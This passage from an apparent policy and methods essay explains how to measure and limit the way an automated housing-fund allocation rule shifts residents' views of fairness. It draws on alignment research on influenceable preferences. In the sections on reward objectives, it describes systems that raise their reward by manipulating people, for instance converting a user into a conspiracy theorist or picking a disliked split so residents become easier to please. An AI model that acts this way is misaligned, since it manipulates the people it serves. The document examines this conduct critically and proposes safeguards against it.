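The authority could instead alternate between two rules that it would defend on their own merits. Suppose its housing committee has approved both a 40 percent and a 50 percent share for tenants. The authority alternates between them every three months, and surveys one random sample of residents at the start of each period and another at the end. If the share that residents call fair rises by 2.3 points in the 50 percent periods and falls by 1.3 points in the 40 percent periods, then half the difference between the two changes, 1.8 points,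 is the effect of the rules. The average of the two changes, 0.5 points per period, is intrinsic drift.

Case B of the formal model illustrates a weakness of alternation. In this case, people's views carry over from one period to the next and move 30 percent of the way towards the current rule in each period. Views would eventually reach 40 if one rule stayed in force and 50 if the other did, a gap of 10 points. Under alternation they swing by less than 2 points, because each rule partly undoes the other's effect. Keeping each rule for a year would widen the swing to about 6 points.

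But longer periods delay the answer. A two-sided Mann–Whitney test can't reach significance at the 5 percent level with fewer than eight periods, four under each rule. Eight periods take two years if each lasts three months, or eight years if each lasts a year. Several towns switching at different times would provide more comparisons.

Alternating between rules is easiest to justify for something people receive repeatedly, such as a monthly bonus, because the differences roughly even out. Someone who needs one kidney or one school place is subject only to the rule in force at the time. Even for repeated awards, people may find it hard to plan when the rule keeps changing and may start to think both rules are arbitrary. A survey could not easily separate this reaction to the experiment from a reaction to the rules themselves.

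### Staggered rollout and comparison areas

If the authority can't train staff in all its towns at once, it can stagger the rollout and draw lots to decide which towns start this year and which start later. The lottery gives every town the same chance of starting early, and the towns that wait show how views change without the agent.

Residents of the waiting towns lose out if the agent works better than the old procedure, and residents of the first towns are harmed if it works worse. The authority should therefore delay the agent in some towns only if it is truly unsure which is better, and should end the delay early if the evidence becomes clear. News that the agent is coming may also change the answers of residents in the waiting towns before it arrives, as the announcement of AI training did in the ultimatum games.

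Analysts must also choose the right towns for comparison. In Case B with a = 0.3, the first towns' views move from 40 to 43 in the first year and to 45.1 in the second. Suppose the next group of towns starts in the second year and also moves from 40 to 43. If analysts compare these new towns with the first towns, which moved 2.1 points that year, the estimated effect is only 0.9 points. Comparing them with towns still waiting for the agent would give the full 3 points.

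Permanent comparison areas would let researchers measure long-term effects, which they can't do with a staggered rollout once every town has the agent. But the authority would need a better reason than research to keep an inferior procedure in some towns for good. It might ask for volunteers, though volunteers may distrust automation more than other towns do. Some resources can't have a comparison area at all. Keeping one region out of a kidney exchange, for example, would shrink the pool and reduce the chances of a match for patients inside and outside that region.

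### A difference-in-differences example

The following figures are an illustration. In towns with the agent, the average share that residents call fair for tenants rises from 40 to 45 percent. In the comparison towns it rises from 40 to 42. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the second change from the first:

(45 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 3

The rule's estimated effect is 3 points, and the other 2 are intrinsic drift. This assumes that both groups of towns would have changed equally without the agent. At least two surveys before the launch can test that assumption. If views in the exposed towns had already been rising one point a year faster than in the other towns, the agent would account for only about 2 of the 3 points.

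Residents of the comparison towns may also hear about the agent from relatives or the news. Suppose this gives them 20 percent of its effect. With e for the full effect and d for intrinsic drift,

d + e = 5

d + 0.2e = 2

Subtracting gives 0.8e = 3, so e = 3.75 and d = 1.25. The simple estimate of 3 was too low because it subtracted part of the rule's effect.

The authority won't usually know how large the spillover is, so it should calculate the result for several values.

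| Share of the effect that reaches comparison towns | Effect of the rule | Intrinsic drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 6.0 | −1.0 |

If the authority has good reason to think views would not have fallen by themselves, it can rule out spillovers above 40 percent. It can also ask people in the comparison towns whether they have heard of the agent, and check whether views changed more in towns near the exposed ones.

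The estimate also includes the effects of everything else introduced with the agent, such as publicity and new application forms. Officials in a third group of towns could apply the same 50 percent share by hand, to separate the effect of the share from the effect of automating it.

A rule can also change who lives in a town. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, note that a system for sorting hospital patients may change which patients come without changing how their symptoms relate to their illnesses. In the same way, tenants may move to towns that treat them better. The average there would then rise because of the rule, even if nobody had changed their mind. A survey that follows the same residents can distinguish such moves from changes of view.

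### Why towns count more than people

People in the same town read the same local news and talk to each other, so their answers tend to be alike. The intra-town correlation measures this as the part of the total variation in answers that lies between towns. With 200 respondents in each town and a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the average is larger than it would be with independent answers by a factor of

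1 + (200 − 1) × 0.05 = 10.95

If the authority surveys 2,000 people in ten towns, their answers therefore carry only as much information as about 183 independent answers (2,000 / 10.95). Spreading the 2,000 respondents over more towns would help much more than adding respondents in the same ten, which would hardly help.

| Towns | Respondents per town | Total respondents | Equivalent independent answers |
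|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 183 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 196 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 580 |

Comparing each town with its own past removes lasting differences between towns, but towns can still change by different amounts. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 2 points. With five exposed and five comparison towns, the 95 percent interval around the estimate of 3 runs from about 0.1 to 5.9. With 20 of each, it runs from 1.7 to 4.3. An analyst who treated every resident as an independent case would get a much narrower interval and might mistake chance variation between towns for an effect of the rule.

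### When everyone gets the rule at once

*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) notes that randomised trials and control groups are often impossible when an organisation deploys a model across a whole system. A national tax rule or organ-allocation policy usually starts everywhere on the same day.

Analysts can still compare groups for which the rule was a large change with groups for which it was a small one. If officials used to give tenants 20 percent in some towns and 45 percent in others, a uniform share of 50 percent is a much bigger change in the first group of towns. If the rule is responsible, views should move more in those towns. The German minimum-wage studies used regional differences in this way. But opinion may already have been changing fastest in the towns where tenants had received the least.

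Frequent surveys before and after the launch also provide evidence. If views have moved by half a point each quarter for two years and then jump by 3 points in the quarter of the launch, the timing is evidence that the rule caused the jump, but it is equally good evidence for anything else that happened in that quarter, such as an election.

Withdrawing the rule can help show whether it caused the change, particularly if towns lose it at different, randomly chosen times. If views revert soon after each withdrawal, the rule was probably sustaining the change. If they don't, the authority has learned little, because a rule's effects can outlast it, as happened with the minimum wage in Zurich. Withdrawal may also wrong people who had planned around the rule.

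When a whole country adopts the rule, it can still be compared with other countries, but each country counts as a single case. Suppose one country adopts the rule and nine similar ones don't. Even if the rule has no effect, the adopting country has a one in ten chance of showing the largest rise. Lowering that chance to 5 percent would require 19 comparison countries, all with comparable surveys. The evidence would be more convincing if several countries adopted the rule at different times and a large change followed each adoption.

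### A monitoring schedule with thresholds

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes three parts of a monitoring plan: a criterion that defines what to detect, a source of data, and a statistical test with an alarm threshold. The paper's example is software that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Doctors may arrange extra care for patients with high predicted risk, and monitoring that ignores this would count the predictions as errors when those patients stay well.

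Feng and colleagues also show that choosing a criterion involves a trade-off. A criterion based on average performance is easy to interpret but can miss problems in a subgroup. A stricter one that covers every subgroup reacts to more kinds of change, but its alarms are harder to interpret. A reasonable compromise for the housing authority would be to track the overall average and the separate averages for tenants and homeowners.

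Suppose the authority has 40 towns and can stagger the launch over two years. Its schedule might look like this:

| Time | What the authority does |
|---|---|
| 12 months before launch | Surveys all 40 towns |
| 1 month before launch | Repeats the survey, publishes its thresholds, then draws lots for the 20 towns that start first |
| Months 3 and 6 | Surveys all towns and leaves the rule unchanged |
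| Month 12 | Surveys all towns, then decides whether to refit the rule |
| Month 24 | Surveys all towns before the other 20 start |

This schedule has four tests after the launch. If each used the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 20 percent. Testing each at 1.25 percent keeps that chance at 5 percent or less but widens the intervals. In the example with 20 towns in each group, the interval around the estimate of 3 would then run from about 1.3 to 4.7.

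If the authority refits the rule at month 12, the later data will partly depend on the new version. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), the strength of this feedback is generally unknown in practice and has to be estimated from the data. The month 24 analysis should account for this feedback, because intervals that ignore it can be too narrow when it is strong.

The authority should decide what it will do about each result before it sees any of them. Otherwise it may call a 3-point change trivial when refitting is convenient and important when refitting is inconvenient. The table uses a limit of 3 points, which in a $10 million repair fund would move $300,000 a year between homeowners and tenants. Another authority could reasonably choose a different limit.

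| Result, measured as the difference from comparison towns | Action |
|---|---|
| The whole interval lies within 3 points of zero | Continue, and refit on schedule |
| The interval excludes zero | Stop refitting to answers from exposed towns, and investigate why views moved |
| The whole interval lies more than 3 points from zero | Also postpone the launch in the waiting towns and ask outside experts to review the rule |
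| The interval includes both zero and a change of more than 3 points | Report that the survey can't settle the question, and don't describe this as "no change" |
| Tenants or homeowners cross a limit but the overall average doesn't | Act as if the average had crossed it |

If two rows apply, the authority should follow the stricter one. The interval from 1.3 to 4.7 excludes zero but extends below 3, so the authority would stop refitting and investigate, while the other 20 towns would keep their launch date. The authority should also look for outside causes and check for spillover whenever the comparison towns change by more than 3 points.

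## Which views a rule should follow after it has changed them

In the housing-repair example, residents considered 40 percent a fair share for tenants before the launch and 45 percent a year later, while the figure in the comparison towns rose only to 42 percent. The agent has been giving tenants 50 percent, and the authority now wants to set the share by what residents consider fair.

The organization running the rule could keep to the original evidence and fix the share at 40 permanently. (Leaving the share at 50 would also freeze the rule, but no survey average supports that figure.) It could instead refit the rule to present views, which would set the share at 45, or follow what people would think without the rule, for which the best estimate is 42. It could also accept that a rule will influence people and limit how much it does so.

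### A decision process with changing preferences

Engineers often model an automated decision-maker with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states of the world, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The decision-maker searches for the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected total reward.

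*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends this to people whose preferences change. In its dynamic reward MDP, a person's state θ includes everything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The model describes one person, but Carroll and colleagues think it could easily be adapted to a group's combined preferences.

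In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob scores the first theory at −100, but seeing it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because the total is zero after two steps and positive after the third. No policy is best by both Bob's original reward function and his changed one, which makes the case "normatively ambiguous". We can't tell from the numbers alone which Bob the system should serve, since the same numbers could describe influence that most people would welcome.

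### Three objectives for one repair fund

In a hypothetical version of the housing case, officials used to give tenants 40 percent. The agent can give them 20, 40 or 50 percent in each of three years, and residents rate each year's division from 0 to 10. Their ratings depend on the share they consider fair at the time.

| Share residents consider fair | Rating of 20 percent | Rating of 40 percent | Rating of 50 percent |
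|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 40 percent | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 percent | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Residents at first think tenants should get 40 percent of the fund. If the agent gives tenants 20 percent for a year, residents get used to it and consider 20 percent fair the next year. Otherwise, a newspaper series about damp flats persuades them that 50 percent is fair. People who consider 20 percent fair are the easiest to please, perhaps because they expect little from the fund.

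The real-time reward objective adds up the ratings people give at the time. Giving tenants 20 percent every year earns 3 + 8 + 8 = 19, while the best alternative, 40 percent followed by two years of 50, earns 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. The agent therefore scores highest by choosing a split that residents dislike in the first year, because this leads them to rate the same split higher in later years.

The initial reward objective scores every year by the residents' opening view, so the agent gives tenants 40 percent throughout. This scores 18 by the opening view, but the residents have read about the damp flats in the meantime and actually give it 6 + 5 + 5 = 16. The natural shifts objective uses the views that people would have held without the agent, so the agent gives tenants 40 percent in the first year and 50 percent in the next two.

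These objectives roughly match refitting, freezing and following counterfactual views. Unlike the real-time agent, an authority that just refits to each survey doesn't plan to change anyone's mind. But if it happens to start at 20 percent, it will stay there after the next survey. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that periodic retraining may not help once people want to remain as the system has made them.

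Planning less far ahead would help in this example, because over two years 20 percent earns only 11 points, while 40 percent followed by 50 percent earns 12. But some influence brings immediate gains and later harms, and only longer planning would include those harms. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets users' attention immediately but later makes them trust the recommendations less.

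They compare eight objectives in all, and find that each of them can reward undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any influence pays if she ends up pleased |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | She can't change her mind, and may be unhappy with what she once wanted |
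| Natural shifts reward | Hers as it would have been without the system | The system can't help her improve on those views, and may still gain from influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how her views develop | Often only inaction is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Some influence pays at once, and the system ignores later costs |
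| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and it may still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | Every view the person could come to hold | Often only inaction is allowed |

Under the final reward objective, the repair agent would choose 20 percent even if it planned for only one year, because residents would rate that division 8 by the end of the year. ParetoUD requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction by every view that people could come to hold. Among the policies that pass, it chooses one that no other beats by one view without being worse by another. If inaction means that officials keep giving tenants 40 percent, any change looks worse to someone who considers 40 fair, so the agent would have to keep the old share.

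The idea of "inaction" fits an allocation agent poorly, because somebody has to divide the money. The officials' old procedure also influenced what residents considered fair, and the model gives no reason to consider that influence more legitimate than the agent's.

### Old, present and counterfactual views

The best argument for freezing the share is that the authority can't justify raising or lowering it by changing people's minds. If the share stays at 40 whatever residents say later, nobody can accuse the authority of manufacturing their consent. Residents can also plan around a rule that doesn't change.

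But the views recorded before the launch may themselves result from injustice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people's preferences may adapt to oppressive conditions. If tenants asked for little because officials had always put homeowners first, a rule fixed to those views would preserve the effect of that treatment long after the officials had stopped.

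Freezing can also slow down later changes of view. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this with equations and simulations of people who each have a personal AI assistant. Circumstances change steadily, and people adapt their values to them at a rate w. The assistant also pulls them, with strength α, towards its picture of their past values, which it updates at a rate λ. In the long run, the number of steps by which people's values are behind their circumstances is

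lag = (α + λ) / (λw)

With the paper's defaults of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, people lag 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant has no influence. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces the lag to 24 steps. As λ approaches zero, which amounts to freezing, the lag grows without limit. Tomašev and colleagues also describe "trust traps", in which people keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, although both are out of date.

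This supports frequent refitting only if, as the model assumes, some set of values suits the circumstances best and experience draws people towards it. Residents dividing a repair fund may have no such guide to what is fair. If they mostly judge fairness by what the rule gives, refitting can preserve the rule's mistakes, as in Case B of the formal model.

The argument for refitting to 45 percent is simpler. Residents hold this view now, after a year of seeing who got repairs. They may know more about the fund than they did before the launch, and a public authority would need a good reason to disregard their present view. The drawback is that the rule produced 3 of the 5 points. If the authority had started with 30 percent, it might have moved residents the other way and been able to cite its survey just as confidently.

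Choosing 42 avoids this while still taking account of rents and newspapers. But surveys can't measure what residents of the exposed towns would think without the agent. Even with 20 towns in each group, the rule's effect is uncertain enough that the figure they would favor without it could be anywhere from 40.7 to 43.3. If a fifth of the effect reached the comparison towns, the best estimate would be 41.25.

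The estimate also becomes less useful with time, because after 20 years some residents will have grown up with the rule. Subtracting the rule's effect discards anything people learned from it. If they now say 45 because they learned from the repairs how bad many rented flats were, the adjusted figure of 42 reflects a less informed view.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the premise that AI systems will inevitably shape people's preferences. One of their proposals is to limit this influence by comparing two policies, the one the system follows and a baseline. If θ_t is a person's preference state at time t, the divergence Δ(t) is the distance between the average θ_t under the system's policy and the average θ_t under the baseline. The system must meet two conditions:

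Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Here δ_max is the cap for any one step, and B is the total influence budget up to step T, the final step. Kanwal and Tran offer this as a sketch and leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline to be decided for each use.

Suppose the housing authority measures divergence as the difference between the share that residents of exposed towns call fair for tenants and the share that residents of comparison towns call fair. It sets a cap of 3 points and a five-year budget of 10 points.

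| Year | Divergence in points | Budget used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

The divergence never exceeds the cap and stops growing in the third year, but the total exceeds the budget in the fifth because a lasting shift adds to the total every year. To stay within the budget, the authority would have to reduce the divergence to 1 point in the fifth year. It might do this by changing the rule to move residents' views back, but that would also influence them. If the authority is concerned only about how much views move, it could instead add up the yearly changes in divergence, which come to 3 points.

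Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast views change, but it does so only partly because it compares views with the baseline rather than with the previous year's views. Under a cap of 3 points, residents' views could still shift by 6 points within a year, from 3 below the baseline to 3 above it. The authority should also measure divergence separately for tenants and homeowners, since opposite shifts would cancel out in the average.

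The choice of baseline can matter more than the limits. After one year, the divergence is 3 points when measured against the comparison towns but 5 when measured against the survey before launch. It might be close to zero against towns where officials give tenants the same 50 percent by hand, because that comparison measures only the effect of automation. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the context, and could be minimal intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. An agent's owner benefits from choosing the baseline that makes the agent's influence look smallest, so someone else should choose it, preferably before the launch.

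A cap is useful because it can stop a large shift in views before anyone has worked out whether the shift is good, but this means it can also block justified change. Suppose residents think that tenants born abroad should get less than other tenants, and a rule treats both groups alike. If living under that rule would shrink the gap that residents consider fair by 6 points, a cap of 3 points would exclude it. The same cap would allow a rule that widened the gap by 2 points. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where existing preferences reflect discrimination or other structural harm.

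Their framework also requires that people endorse the outcome in retrospect and that the system doesn't add to their factual errors. A system has to meet every requirement, so people's endorsement doesn't exempt it from the cap. People also make that retrospective judgement with the preferences they have at the end, which the system may have shaped. The authority would probably do better to treat the cap and the budget as alarms. When the agent reached a limit, the authority would stop refitting and find out what kind of change had occurred, but wouldn't automatically reverse it.

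### Permissible change and manipulation

To judge what kind of change has occurred, the authority has to ask how it came about. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They argue that people have preferences about how their preferences form, in addition to the preferences about what they want that Frankfurt described. A resident may be glad to change her mind because of evidence about damp flats, but object to reaching the same view because the authority hid some figures from her.

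Franklin and colleagues draw on two tests from earlier writers. The first is whether people can understand why they hold a preference, which they can't if they were unaware of the process that produced it. Under the second, influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Publishing every award with the reasons for it would probably pass both tests, but publishing only the awards that make tenants look well treated would fail them.

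A change that comes from getting used to a rule is harder to classify. The authority may have hidden nothing and intended no influence, yet residents may not realise that a year of equal division has changed their view. Both tests count against such a change, although "manipulation" seems the wrong word when nobody set out to cause it. Franklin and colleagues leave the exact boundary of permissible change to later work. The tests of endorsement described earlier would help the authority judge cases near that boundary.

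The authority could also ask residents before the launch which influences on their views they would accept. For example, they might accept the influence of their experience with the fund, but not of publicity from the company that built the agent. Their answers wouldn't settle every case, since a person may later value her new view more than her old wish to avoid being influenced. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

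### Terms agreed by those affected

Under all four options, the rule follows some set of views. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. They treat preferences as evidence about these, and argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that everyone affected has negotiated. For a repair fund, such standards might put dangerous defects first and treat equally urgent claims alike, whoever owns the home.

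An average is a poor substitute for an agreement among the people affected. If 80 homeowners say that tenants should get 35 percent and 20 tenants say 60 percent, the average is 40 percent, which neither group has agreed to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the people whom a decision could harm most, who often know more about its effects, may sometimes deserve extra weight. They also argue that a system with power over people should follow standards that nobody affected could reasonably reject.

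Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that when people don't agree, designers can use terms that people would hypothetically accept, or let each party run its own system where this does little harm to others. Separate systems wouldn't help here, because the dispute is over how to split the fund between tenants and homeowners. Hypothetical agreement gives a lot of power to whoever decides what people would accept.

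Negotiators may also have got used to the rule, so negotiation doesn't remove the problem of influence, but it does make people state reasons that others can challenge. The authority could set the share at 42 for now and ask a panel of tenants and homeowners, some of them from towns without the agent, whether the reasons behind the other 3 points justify going to 45. If the authority and both groups agree before the launch on how the panel will work and what evidence it will see, the rule will have had less chance to influence the terms on which they judge it.
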